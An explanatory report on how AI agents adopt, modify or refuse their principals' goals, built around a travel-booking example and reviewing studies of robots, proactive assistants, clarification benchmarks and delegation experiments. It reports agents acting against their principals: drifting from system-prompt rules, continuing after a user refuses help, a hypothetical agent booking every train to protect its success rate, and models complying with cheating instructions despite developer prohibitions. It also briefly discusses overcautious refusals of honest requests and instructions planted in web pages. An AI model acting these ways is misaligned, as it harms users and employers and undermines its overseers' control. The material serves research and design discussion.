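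Menon and colleagues also tested the models in a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told them to put insured patients first. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at every step, and messages urged the models to treat the sickest first. Most models kept to the insurance rule. The standard Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 were less consistent, so they received higher drift scores. But these scores don't distinguish a model that lost track of the rule from one that decided the rule was wrong.

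In the emergency-room task, only Qwen3 drifted notably after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues thought this was mainly because sorting patients is simpler than trading stocks. Developers have since released newer models, so the results are better evidence of how models can drift from their instructions than of how often current models do.

### What the tests leave open

Arike and colleagues followed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as having goals if doing so helps to predict its behaviour, and made no claims about what goes on inside the models. They asked the models to state their goals at the end of some runs, and models that had drifted further were more likely to state the wrong one. This makes the scores more believable as a measure of behaviour, but a model that copies patterns could also copy its stated goal from its recent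 actions.

In Adams and Dickinson's devaluation experiments, the lever stayed the same and only the rats' attitude to the pellets changed. In these tests of language models, researchers usually try to change the model's goal by changing the text it reads, which is also its stimulus. If the model then behaves differently, it may represent what the principal wants, or it may have learned a separate response to each kind of instruction. To tell these apart, researchers would have to find something inside the model that represents the goal, change it while leaving the text alone, and see whether the behaviour changed.

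The evidence still helps in choosing between the accounts. It gives little support to the idea that people take on others' goals without evaluating them at all, and none of it shows that taking on a goal requires deliberation. The infants helped within seconds, and a one-line rule can make a program's goal depend on Ana's.

Castelfranchi's formula therefore holds up better than his remark that the agent "decides". A goal counts as adopted as long as it still depends on the other agent's goal, however it began. The assistant who once chose to help Ana and now books her trains out of habit no longer meets that condition. Judging by its behaviour, GPT-5.1 met it in the reversed investment task, though nobody has shown that it decided to adopt the goal.

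An agent may still need to make decisions for other reasons. Software that adopts Ana's goal whenever it believes she wants a ticket would also adopt the thief's goal if his message looked enough like hers.

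## How far may a helper depart from what was asked?

Suppose Ana writes, "Book me on Friday's 7:10 so that I'm in Milan by ten." Her agent adopts the goal, then finds that the 7:10 train won't arrive until 10:40 because of engineering works. If it books that train as she asked, she will miss the start of her meeting. It could instead disobey her instruction and book the 6:40, which would still get her there before ten, as she wanted.

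Falcone and Castelfranchi thought that a real collaborator, unlike a tool, should sometimes depart from what the client asked, and should be able to oppose her request for her own sake. To do this, it has to reason about her plans and interests.

### Levels of help

Help can be classified by what the helper does with the plan and the result in a request. Cantucci and Falcone's *Autonomous Critical Help by a Robotic Assistant* (2022) also lists subhelp, a category from earlier work by Castelfranchi and Falcone.

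| Level | What the helper does | Ana's trip |
|---|---|---|
| Subhelp | Achieves only part of the result | Reserves a seat but leaves her to pay for it |
| Literal help | Does exactly what she asked | Books the 7:10 |
| Overhelp | Does more, without changing her plan | Books the 7:10 and a return ticket |
| Critical help | Achieves the result by a different plan | Books the 6:40 because the 7:10 arrives too late |
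| Critical overhelp | Changes the plan and does more | Books the 6:40 and a return ticket |
| Hypercritical help | Serves a goal or interest she hadn't considered, and doesn't fully achieve the result she asked for | Books nothing, because the trip clashes with a medical appointment she forgot |

How far a purchase departs from Ana's request depends on why she made the request. If she chose the 7:10 train because a friend travels on it, being on that train is part of the result she wants, and a ticket for the 6:40 is the wrong ticket. An agent that misunderstands her reasons will therefore misjudge how far it is departing from her request.

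The levels don't measure how much harm a departure can do. Buying Ana a non-refundable return ticket for €90 is only overhelp, while moving her to a train that leaves ten minutes earlier at the same fare is critical help. She would probably mind the return ticket more. With the medical appointment, the agent could provide most of the benefit without departing from her request, by pointing out the clash and letting her decide which to miss. If it books nothing and doesn't tell her, she may not learn that she has no ticket until she is on the platform.

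Castelfranchi's colleague Rosaria Conte thought that personal assistants would have to go beyond explicit requests. In *Artificial social intelligence*, Conte (1999) called any such help "overhelp" and listed three things the assistant would need to consider. The requested task may interfere with the user's other current goals, such as keeping a medical appointment. The user may also have potential goals that emerge only in certain circumstances. For example, people may not care about having a good reputation until they have a bad one. Finally, the user's interests may conflict with what the user wants now.

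Conte doubted that an assistant could settle such matters by adding up benefits and drawbacks. People reorder their preferences when they learn something new, and they often refuse to trade one goal for another. Ana might take a slower train to save €20 but refuse to miss her daughter's birthday for any amount of money.

### Why a more capable helper is less predictable

The rule-based script from the start of this report could only order the 7:10 or fail. An agent that can compare trains, read a calendar and check for engineering works might book the 6:40, a coach or a hotel for Thursday night. Falcone and Castelfranchi accepted this as a drawback of intelligence. The better an agent is at solving problems and choosing between alternatives, the less quickly and passively it obeys, and the more likely it is to do something its client didn't expect.

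Ana mainly loses knowledge of the means. She can't be sure which ticket she will get, but if the agent has understood her, she can be more confident of reaching Milan by ten than she could with the script. This is a good exchange if she cares only about the result, but not if other arrangements depend on which train she takes.

Conte noticed an apparent paradox: designers responded to this problem by making assistants safer through less autonomy, although their applications needed assistants with more. An assistant that consults its user at every step is hardly worth having. She wanted one that could judge its own limits. It would check its plan for likely mistakes and for interference with the user's other goals, and turn to the user when it couldn't resolve a conflict itself. Such an assistant might handle the change of train alone but ask Ana to choose between the meeting and the doctor.

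Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*, applied a similar idea to a robot that learns how far to trust its own predictions about a user. They designed an experiment to show that the robot could keep users satisfied even as its ability to understand them got worse. This self-assessment matters more as a helper departs further from the request, because it relies less on what the person said and more on its own understanding of them.

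### Conflicts caused by good intentions

Falcone and Castelfranchi argued that a client might object even to a helper that has understood her request and has no selfish motive, because the helper, in taking initiative, may either endanger her goals or exceed its role.

An agent can endanger Ana's goals because it sees only part of her plan. Suppose a client has promised to send a driver to meet the 7:10. If the agent moves her to the 6:40 without telling anyone else, she will arrive before the driver. If it adds a return ticket, it may duplicate one that Chiara has already bought. Ana may also know that the agent's solution won't work, perhaps because the 6:40 is late every Friday.

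The agent can exceed its role even if its solution is perfect. If Ana's employer allows only the travel office to change trains, the agent has no authority to choose the 6:40. Falcone and Castelfranchi say a helper is entitled to do something if it is common knowledge that the client is committed not to oppose it or be astonished by it. They thought that helpers usually have this entitlement, so most conflicts over it end quickly, but that serious ones can arise in organisations and between people with different roles.

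Common knowledge is a hard condition for software to meet. After Ana has accepted several changes of train, her agent may correctly predict that she will accept another, but she may not know that it is relying on that prediction. A setting that reads "may change my train if the fare is no higher" would give Ana and her agent the same expectation.

In *A Cognitive Approach to Model Intelligent Collaboration in Human-Robot Interaction*, Cantucci and Falcone consider the conflict from the client's side. In their example, a museum visitor asks a robot to take him to a famous Picasso. The robot suggests Michelangelo instead, because the Picasso room is crowded and the visitor likes the Renaissance. Or it suggests a break at the bar, because his sensors show low blood sugar. The visitor may not understand why the robot changed the plan, or may doubt that it is acting for his benefit. He may find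 its behaviour unacceptable, or deny its right to make suggestions about his health.

They want the robot to explain itself, at least to deal with misunderstandings and doubts. It can do so while working out how to help or when presenting the result. The timing matters for the other two conflicts. Someone who thinks his blood sugar is none of the robot's business is unlikely to change his mind when he hears its reasons, but an explanation beforehand gives him a chance to say no.

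### A robot that changes the visitor's tour

In their 2022 pilot study, Cantucci and Falcone tested critical help with Nao, a humanoid robot that acted as the assistant in a virtual museum. Nao asked each of 26 people for their favourite artistic period, the periods that didn't interest them and how much detail they wanted. Its program also contained the museum curators' rating of each period's "relevance", based on the originality and historical impact of its art. It then chose a tour as follows:

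- If the curators gave the visitor's favourite period the highest rating, Nao offered that period, although sometimes with more or less detail than the visitor wanted.
- Otherwise, it looked for a highly rated period in the same broad category. Someone who asked for Cubism might get Surrealism, since both are modern art.
- If it found none, it tried a neighbouring category, and as a last resort it chose at random from the periods the visitor hadn't ruled out.

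Cantucci and Falcone counted a tour of the favourite period as literal help and any other tour as critical help. The 11 people who received literal help rated their satisfaction with the recommendation at 4.36 out of 5 on average, and the 15 who received critical help rated theirs at 3.00. Of those 15, seven gave a 4 or 5, four gave a 3 and four gave a 1. Cantucci and Falcone describe 73% of the critical-help ratings as positive, but this includes the 3s, and without them the figure is 47%.

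The comparison between the groups is weak because the robot did not assign the two kinds of help at random. People received literal help only if the curators rated their favourite period highly, so they may have seen better tours than the people who received critical help, or had different tastes.

It is also doubtful that a changed tour was critical help. A visitor who asks for Impressionism and gets Romanticism has not received the same result by different means, unless all he wanted was a good tour. The robot used the curators' ratings to decide when to depart from a request, so a visitor could reasonably wonder whose goals it was serving. Cantucci and Falcone assumed that the curators wanted to satisfy visitors. That may be a fair assumption in a museum, but Ana shouldn't make it about an agent that chooses between trains using a railway's own rankings.

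Cantucci and Falcone published a second account of the pilot in the same year. Its 26 rows of answers match the first account's in all but one cell, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same people and aren't independent evidence. The rows contain only 24 different participant numbers, which may be a labelling mistake or may mean that two people took part twice. In the second account, Nao also explained its choices after the tour and let people revise their ratings. Three of the people who had received critical help answered again, and two of them raised their satisfaction, from 1 to 4 and from 3 to 4, which is encouraging but very limited evidence.

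A larger experiment avoided some of these problems by giving everyone both kinds of help. In *Redefining User Expectations*, Cantucci, Falcone and Marini (2024) had 84 visitors each take two virtual tours, in random order, at the exit of the Palazzo delle Esposizioni in Rome. The literal tour showed the most relevant works from the period the visitor had asked for. The critical tour could include important works from other periods, and took account of how well the visitor tolerated crowds. The researchers simulated crowds by partly obscuring the pictures and adding background noise. *Effects of Robot's Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario*, by Cantucci, Marini and Falcone, gives a detailed analysis of the results.

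| Average rating | Literal help | Critical help |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the tour (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.52 |
| Robot's choice, given the visitor's stated tastes (1 to 5) | 3.82 | 3.48 |
| Surprise (−5 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.49 |

Visitors preferred the critical tour but were less satisfied with the robot's choice of it. All three differences were statistically significant in the researchers' models. People may like what an independent helper achieves but be uneasy about its independence. A simpler explanation is that the second question had visitors compare the robot's choice with the tastes they had expressed, which favours literal help almost by definition.

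The better rating for the critical tour should also be treated with some caution. The increase was significant only among people who took the critical tour first, although Cantucci and colleagues describe it in their discussion as independent of order. The critical tour may also have benefited from less simulated crowding, in which case people may partly have been rating how clearly they could see the pictures.

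These studies suggest that some people accept a changed request and others strongly dislike it, even when the stakes are low. They also give a reason to measure satisfaction with the result separately from satisfaction with the helper. But we can't infer from them how often people would accept a changed train ticket, because a disappointing virtual tour wastes only a few minutes, while a changed ticket could make someone miss a meeting.

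### Assistants that act without a request

Falcone and Castelfranchi expected that agents would also help people who hadn't asked for anything. Developers now call such agents proactive, and several benchmarks test whether the agents can tell when to help.

*HALO* (2026) covers ten everyday domains and four kinds of need: dependency, blockage, risk and opportunity. The agent has to look for evidence, then judge whether, when and how far to help. Evidence that justifies a reminder may not justify a purchase. For example, if Ana has a meeting in Milan and no matching ticket in her inbox, the agent has good reason to remind her about the train, but perhaps not to buy a ticket, because she may be travelling by car. Reminders in the test tended to be more acceptable, and less often rested on an insufficient diagnosis, when the agent had read the relevant local content.

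Agents can fail by doing too little as well as too much. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, describes one that didn't start a user's morning weather routine when it should have. Another assumed without evidence that the user wanted to shop, then opened a shopping app and the user's personal page without asking. A third correctly worked out that on Tuesday afternoons the user deletes screenshots more than 30 days old, but it got lost among previews and pop-ups and failed to delete them. The benchmark has a separate category for agents that go ahead after the user rejects their help.

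Reasoning step by step can make an agent worse at deciding whether to help. In an example from *ProAgentBench* (2026), a user had several browser tabs open, including a page about Google's Gemini. When a model answered directly, it correctly predicted that the user needed no help. When it reasoned step by step, it speculated about what the user might be researching and concluded that they needed information. One example can't show how often this happens, but *ProAgentBench* recommends answering directly, or combining several attempts, when false alarms are a concern.

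The wording of an offer also affects whether people welcome it. In the user study for *ProAgent* (2025), a system that offers help based on what its sensors detect, participants preferred concrete information such as arrival times and price comparisons. When an assistant asked whether they needed help, they often found the question an unnecessary interruption. Ana would get more from "The 7:10 now arrives at 10:40, but the 6:40 has seats" than from an offer to help with her journey. About 85% of the participants gave positive feedback, but 90% had never used a proactive assistant, so novelty may explain some of their enthusiasm.

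### Asking too much and too little

In the theory of assistance games, an agent that is unsure whether to depart from a request should ask when the answer is worth more than the interruption. Current models often misjudge when to ask. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from long tasks and let agents question a simulated user. A language-model judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked anything. Google's Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little, doing so in 31% of such trials.

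Across all models, the judge found too little clarification in 26% of the trials where the agent asked questions, and in 48% of the trials where it asked questions and failed the task. Poor questions may have caused some of these failures, but harder tasks could also lead to both poor questions and failure. The percentages exclude trials where the agent asked nothing.

Other studies have found that agents tend to ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a test of ten language models in which this problem got worse as conversations got longer, and another in which agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them. Such an agent might guess Ana's date of birth to complete the order form. *AgentAbstain* pairs tasks in which the agent should act with similar ones in which it shouldn't, so an agent can't do well by always stopping.

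Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models simply told to ask for clarification asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead trained a model with two rewards, one based on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer and the other on whether the query was ambiguous. Their model beat the strongest rival method on three question-answering tests, despite being smaller than the model that method used.

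A high rate of asking can hide poor judgement, because an agent that questions every request will catch all the vague ones. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore reports both how often its trained agent asked about vague instructions (85.6%) and how often it made the right decision across all instructions, clear ones included (83.95%). Some of the methods it compares asked about vague instructions at similar rates but differed substantially in overall accuracy.

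Researchers have given less attention to when an agent should ask. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the broader benchmarks for long tasks do not vary the point at which an agent can get clarification. Timing matters because a question about the 6:40 is of little use after the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket for it.

### Misjudged help and results nobody wanted

An agent may exceed its authority because it has misjudged what would help, or because it is pursuing something its principal never wanted. For example, one agent might buy Ana a €400 first-class ticket because it thinks she needs to arrive rested. Another, whose training rewarded completed bookings, might reserve her a seat on every train that morning to keep its success rate from falling. Both have overspent, but the first would choose a cheaper seat if Ana told it she didn't mind being tired, while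 the second might continue because its behaviour never depended on what she wanted.

The phone assistant that opened the shopping app seems to have been trying to help, but mistakenly assumed that the user wanted to shop. Continuing after a refusal is harder to excuse as a mistaken attempt to help, although an agent that does so may have lost track of the refusal.

It can be hard to tell the two kinds of failure apart from what an agent did. For example, if a developer tests a new model and finds only that it doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, either kind could explain the result.

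The two failures need different remedies. An agent that misjudges what would help may improve if it understands people better or asks at the right moments. An agent that pursues an unwanted result may understand what Ana wants and still not act on it, so it needs different training or limits it can't bypass. A developer deciding whether to release a model has reason to worry about both, because a user loses money to an unauthorised payment whichever failure caused it.

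### What the five views recommend

If the 7:10 will be late and the agent can reach Ana, most of the theories lead to similar behaviour. Joint-intention theory has the clearest rule: if she and the agent share the plan of using the 7:10, it must tell her when it discovers that the plan won't work. If delegation transfers authority, the agent must ask her when its mandate covers only that train. In an assistance game, it asks her when the expected benefit of asking is greater than the inconvenience. On Castelfranchi's account, it has a reason to look for another way of reaching Milan by ten, as long as Ana has entitled it to change the plan. Under Luck and d'Inverno's rules, it should do whatever best serves its own motivations, so its behaviour depends on how the designer set them.

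The views differ if Ana's phone is off and only one seat is left on the 6:40. An assistance-game helper would buy the seat if it was confident enough that she would want it. Castelfranchi's helper could also buy it, if it was entitled to. An agent with a mandate only for the 7:10 could not buy the seat, however sure it was that she would want it. A partner under joint-intention theory would still have to tell her what had happened, even if it had found a good solution.

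A reasonable design would combine these answers. The mandate should set the outer limits, because Ana and her employer can check those in advance but can't easily check the agent's confidence. Within those limits, the agent can use what it has learned about her to choose between acting and asking. It should report any change of plan, since the driver and her colleagues may be relying on the original one.

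### When to ask and when to tell

Some departures need Ana's consent beforehand, while for others it is enough to tell her promptly. Part of the difference is how cheaply she could undo a mistake. In an example with invented numbers, the agent is 90% sure that she would prefer the 6:40. If it is wrong and the ticket stands, she loses €60. If she reads its message in time, which happens 80% of the time, she can cancel for €5. The expected loss from booking first and telling her afterwards is

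0.1 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60) = €1.60

If a question would cost Ana the equivalent of €3, counting the interruption and the risk of losing the seat, the agent should book the ticket and tell her. If the ticket can't be cancelled, the expected loss is 0.1 × 60 = €6, so the agent should ask first. Telling her protects her only if she is likely to read the message in time to act on it, so the agent should also ask if the ticket is refundable but she reads only 20% of its messages in time. The expected loss is then €4.90.

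The calculation assumes that Ana answers questions correctly and that all the costs fall on her. It also doesn't give the agent any authority it lacked. With those limits in mind, the choices for her trip might look like this:

- The agent can make choices that she left open, such as the carriage, and include them in the usual confirmation.
- It can move her to a refundable seat on the 6:40 at the same fare if its mandate allows this, but must tell her at once what it changed, why, and how long she has to cancel.
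- It needs her consent to buy a non-refundable ticket she didn't ask for, spend beyond its limit, or make a change that affects someone else, such as moving the meeting.
- It also needs her consent to put one of her goals ahead of another, as it would by cancelling the trip for the sake of the medical appointment.

Ana can consent in advance so that the agent doesn't have to keep asking her. A rule such as "add a return ticket if it costs less than €30" makes one kind of overhelp part of the request. It also entitles the agent to buy the ticket, which a guess about her preferences can't do.

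Waiting for consent can do irreversible harm too. In the museum example, Cantucci and Falcone also imagine that the visitor's sensors show a dangerous abnormality in his heart rate, and the robot calls a doctor or an ambulance. The call goes far beyond his request to see the Picasso and affects other people, but a false alarm would do much less harm than a delay if he were really ill and unable to answer.

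Most travel problems have a less drastic solution. If the railway lets customers hold a seat for a few hours without paying, the agent can hold one on the 6:40 and then ask Ana whether she wants it. She keeps the chance to catch the earlier train, and she doesn't have to undo anything if she would rather be late.

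## Which goals should an agent refuse?

Suppose Ana has dinner with an old friend in Milan and asks her agent to claim the €60 bill as a client dinner. An obedient agent files the claim, and her employer pays for a private meal. An agent that screens its goals might refuse, but it might also refuse an honest claim the following week because the client has the same surname as the friend.

Most theories of goal adoption give the employer little protection. In an assistance game with one person, the helper shares Ana's reward, so it takes the employer's €60 into account only if Ana cares about it. Castelfranchi's double filter lets the request through if filing the claim serves a goal the agent already has, such as keeping Ana happy. An agent needs some further reason to refuse if it is to protect other people from its principal.

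### Obligations and desires in one agent

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) supplied such a reason by giving an agent obligations as well as beliefs, intentions and desires. Desires are the agent's internal motives, and obligations are external ones, such as norms and commitments to others.

Each of the four components contains rules of the form "if a, then w". The agent starts with a set of observations and adds conclusions to it one at a time. It can use a rule only if the condition is already in the set and the result doesn't contradict anything there. So when two rules conflict, the one the agent uses first blocks the other.

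Ana's agent might have these rules:

- Belief: if the guest was only a friend, the dinner was private.
- Obligation: if a dinner was private, don't claim it.
- Obligation: if you don't make a claim that Ana asked for, tell her.
- Desire: if Ana asks for a claim, make it.

The agent has observed that the guest was only a friend and that Ana wants the claim made. It uses its beliefs first and concludes that the dinner was private. An agent that Broersen and colleagues call selfish puts desires before obligations, so it next adds "make the claim", which blocks the rule against claiming private dinners. An agent they call social puts obligations first, so it adds "don't make the claim" and then "tell Ana", and her request no longer has any effect.

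Even a social agent can break its obligations if it ranks earlier intentions above both obligations and desires. If it decided on Thursday to claim every receipt from the trip, it files the claim unless something makes it reconsider. Broersen and colleagues call such agents stable because they stick to their decisions.

The four components can be ranked in 24 ways, but the paper considers only the six in which beliefs come first, because letting desires override beliefs is wishful thinking. Obligations come before desires in three of the six.

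"Selfish" is a poor name for an agent whose only desire is to please Ana. The architecture also doesn't specify whether her request counts as a desire. If the agent has promised to work for her, her request creates an obligation, which conflicts with the obligation not to make false claims. Ranking obligations above desires doesn't settle that conflict. In the simplest version of the architecture, every rule has its own priority, so the designer has to decide in advance whether honesty comes before obedience, and BOID provides no basis for that choice.

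Another difficulty is that an obligation can matter before it applies. In an example that Broersen and colleagues take from earlier work, Al has promised one task to Bob and another to Chris, but he can't do both. If he decides not to do Bob's, he must tell Bob. That duty arises only after Al decides, but the prospect of it may affect his decision. The full architecture therefore works out several complete sets of conclusions and then selects one. *BOID* (Pandzic, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) later added a component for anticipating future goals.

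### When breaking a rule has a price

In decision theory, an agent adopts a partner's goal, or complies with a norm, when it expects a better result that way, so obligations don't have to be represented separately. Suppose Bruno could print the handouts for a pitch that he and Ana are giving together. If winning is worth 20 to him and the handouts raise their chance of winning by 10 percentage points, printing them is worth 2. He adopts the goal if he counts the effort as a loss of less than 2.

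The same arithmetic applies to the dinner. Suppose an agent counts only Ana's money, and a false claim that her employer detects costs her a €300 penalty. The claim is then worth

60 − 300p

where p is the probability of detection. At 10%, the claim is worth €30 and the agent files it. At 25%, it would lose €15 on average, so the agent refuses. BOID's social agent refuses in both cases, because the probability of getting caught plays no part in its rule.

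A designer could make the agent count the employer's €60 loss as well. The claim then only moves money from one party to the other, so any risk of a penalty is enough to make the agent refuse. But with no risk, the agent is indifferent between filing and refusing, and most people would expect an honest assistant to refuse. The designer could add a value for honesty, but would then have to decide how large it should be.

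An agent that weighs consequences does have an advantage in emergencies. If Ana's daughter is in hospital and the only remaining seat costs €95, the agent can exceed the €80 limit set by Ana's employer. A social BOID agent with a plain rule about the limit would not buy the seat, although its designer could have written an exception. The employer may still prefer the rule, since an agent that can justify exceeding a limit for a good purpose can also do so for a bad one.

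### Cheating through a machine

A human assistant might feel uncomfortable about the false claim and decline to make it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this restraint disappears when people delegate to machines. In the task, a participant privately sees ten die rolls and reports them, earning from one cent for a reported 1 to six cents for a reported 6.

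In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for what to report on each possible roll. Others chose a set of training examples in which the reports were accurate, sometimes too high, or always 6. The rest set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How people made their reports | Share who were honest |
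|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Writing explicit rules | About 75% |
| Choosing training examples | About 50% |
| Setting a goal on the dial | About 15% |

In a second study, with 801 people, those in the three machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were much the same. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would cheat more when they could get a machine to cheat without telling it how, for example by turning a dial towards profit instead of typing "report a 6 when I roll a 2".

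The 15% figure should be interpreted with some care, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a participant who moved it a single notch counted as a partial cheater. But the main findings held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported numbers instead, and when they changed the dial's labels.

In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and the researchers passed these to language models and to 975 human agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them, and there was no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. Both kinds of agent nearly always followed honest instructions. When the instructions asked for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, although complying would have earned them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o and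 Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. The models still complied more often than the humans when each received instructions written for the other kind of agent.

A fourth study used a task closer to Ana's expenses. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Köbis and colleagues report that the models complied less often with requests to declare no income than they had with requests in the die-roll task. Full compliance was still the most common response from each of the four models.

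Developers have since replaced all four models, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how often a current agent would file Ana's claim. The finding about people will probably hold for longer. Many people who take on somebody else's goal still apply their own standards, and an employer who replaces them with software loses a check that nobody had to design.

### Delegation that helps a group

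Delegation had a better effect in the experiment reported in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022). Six players each started with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, each player put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, there was a 90% chance that they would all lose everything.

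If everyone pays 2 units a round, the group reaches the target exactly and each player is left with 20. A player who pays nothing keeps all 40 if the other five make up the difference, but if too many players try this, everyone will probably end up with nothing.

Some participants played for themselves, while others chose one of five simple programs at the start to play for them and made no further decisions. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, describes these programs. Three always gave the same amount (0, 2 or 4). A "compensator" gave only when the others had given no more than 10 units in the previous round, and a "reciprocal" program gave only when they had given at least 10. Participants saw the programs labelled with letters rather than names that might suggest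 which was fair. In another version of the experiment, participants set a program's responses themselves.

| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 (66.7%) |
| Programs that people chose | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Programs that people customised | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| Three people and three programs | 11 of 16 (68.8%) |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation worked as a commitment. A person who has handed over the game can't stop paying in round six because somebody else paid nothing in round five. This fits the result for mixed groups, in which people who could still change their minds played alongside fixed programs taken from groups that had succeeded.

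However, there were so few groups that two more successes would have raised the human groups' success rate to 83%. The human groups' results also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers hadn't assigned people at random to play or delegate. Payoffs varied more when people delegated, which suggests that some participants kept more by letting others pay.

People can also gain from handing over a negotiation. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately knew what the colours were worth to them, so a trade could leave both sides better off. Each player played three games, with a different kind of help from the same language model available in each: an adviser that suggested offers, a coach that commented on the player's own offer, or a delegate that acted for the player. Players decided on every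 turn whether to use it.

Although 44% of the participants liked the adviser best and only 19% the delegate, the groups' total gains rose significantly only when they had access to the delegate. The model's offers created more joint value than people's own offers in all three games, but players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored them. Zhu and colleagues call this a "human filter". Delegates also raised the gains of players who weren't using the model by 21.6%. There was weaker evidence that delegating made the player who did it better off.

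### Why the results differ

These experiments appear to give conflicting results on whether delegation makes people behave better or worse. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists delegation's effect on cooperation and honesty as a question for research. But much of the difference in results may come from who bears the loss and whether they can object.

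The money lost to cheating came from the researchers in the die-roll task and from the Red Cross in the tax task, and neither could refuse a false report. In the chip game, a delegate couldn't take anything from another player this way, because every trade needed somebody to accept it. In the collective-risk game, people who chose a program that contributed nothing put their own money at risk along with everyone else's.

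The form of the instruction probably matters too. Participants in the collective-risk game chose or set a definite pattern of payments, which is closer to writing a rule than to turning a dial, so they could hardly pretend not to know what "pay 0 every round" would do. Earlier experiments with human delegates, which Fernández Domingos and colleagues review, suggest the same. When people could choose someone else to divide money for them, they tended to pick whoever gave away least, and so avoided some of the blame.

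No single experiment has varied these features one at a time, so this explanation remains a guess. It suggests that an agent most needs to be able to refuse when the other party can't protect itself. Ana's agent can bargain hard with a hotel because the hotel can turn down a bad offer, but it needs to be able to refuse to file a false expense claim, because her employer can't turn down a claim that looks genuine.

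The chip game also shows that screening can prevent profitable trades. The people who overrode the model's offers were exercising judgement, much like the human agents who prevented cheating by refusing to misreport die rolls.

### Instructions from strangers

So far, the doubtful goal has come from Ana. Her agent also reads web pages, emails and attachments written by strangers, and any of these may contain a sentence that looks like an instruction. A language model receives all of it as text. If it adopted every goal it read, anyone whose text reached it could become its principal.

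Developers' main remedy is to rank the sources of instructions. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, put OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from an application's developer, then those from the user. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly lists Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models and their users as the parties whose instructions count. Under it, Claude should treat instructions in documents and search results as information.

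Under such a ranking, Ana's agent can learn from a railway's web page that the 7:10 is late, but it doesn't have to obey an order on the page to buy a different ticket. If she asks it to do whatever Bruno's email says, she gives the email some of her authority, as in the chains of delegation discussed earlier. If her employer set up the agent, the employer's fare limit outranks her wish to travel first class.

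A ranking works only if the model follows it. Köbis and colleagues in effect tested this when they tried to stop models from cheating. They wrote three warnings: a general reminder about fairness, a statement that misreporting die rolls is dishonest, and an outright prohibition. They put each warning either in the developer's system prompt or at the end of the user's request.

GPT-4 usually stopped cheating whichever warning it received. The other three models usually kept cheating despite every warning except the prohibition at the end of the user's request. When the same prohibition was in the system prompt, they usually followed the user's instruction to cheat, contrary to the ranking. The prohibition may have worked better at the end because the model read it last, or because it looked like part of what the user wanted. Either way, these models didn't reliably put the developer's instructions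 first. Newer models may do better, but a developer has to test that, since writing down an order of priority doesn't ensure that a model follows it.

A model that follows the ranking perfectly may still file Ana's false claim. She is a legitimate user, and if nobody above her has mentioned expenses, no instruction outranks her request. The ranking determines who may give the agent goals, but whether a goal is acceptable depends on how it would affect other people.

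### Who should do the refusing

The strongest reason to let the agent refuse is that it may be the only one that knows enough to do so. The employer sees a claim for a client dinner, while the agent has read the message in which Ana arranged to meet her friend. A court or an auditor might discover the truth, but only after the employer has paid, and they would probably not investigate a €60 claim.

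An agent that screens requests will make mistakes, and when most requests are honest, most of its refusals may be mistaken. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 expense claims are false. An agent that catches 90% of those and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones will block 18 false claims and 49 honest ones, so nearly three quarters of the claims it blocks will be honest. If thousands of companies use the same model, it may also wrongly refuse the same kinds of people at all of them. People who are wrongly refused need someone with the power to overrule the agent.

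Ana can also easily get around one agent's refusal by trying a less strict agent. A law applies to her whichever agent she uses, and it lets her contest the decision. But the law works less well when nobody has clearly ordered the wrongdoing. Köbis and colleagues mention a program for setting rents, advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", that engaged in unlawful price-fixing. Raising rents is an ordinary business goal, so an agent that examined only the goal would have had no reason to refuse it. The wrongdoing was in how the program pursued the goal, so an agent has to screen its own plans as well as the requests it receives.

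For many doubtful requests, the agent can make the principal state the facts instead of refusing. Before filing the claim, it can ask Ana which client she had dinner with. An honest user can answer in a few seconds, but a dishonest one has to type the lie herself, and the die-roll experiments suggest that many people who would turn a dial towards profit won't do that. The experiments didn't test this kind of question, and it wouldn't stop everyone, since some people wrote openly dishonest instructions.

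If Ana names a client when the agent has good evidence that she was with a friend, or if she tells it to lie, the agent should refuse and tell her that it has refused. Otherwise she may assume that it is submitting the claim, which is also the risk with hypercritical help. The case for refusing is strongest when the agent knows the relevant facts and the person who would lose out can't object. If the agent only suspects that the claim is false, it does better to ask Ana or pass the claim to someone at the company who can check it.

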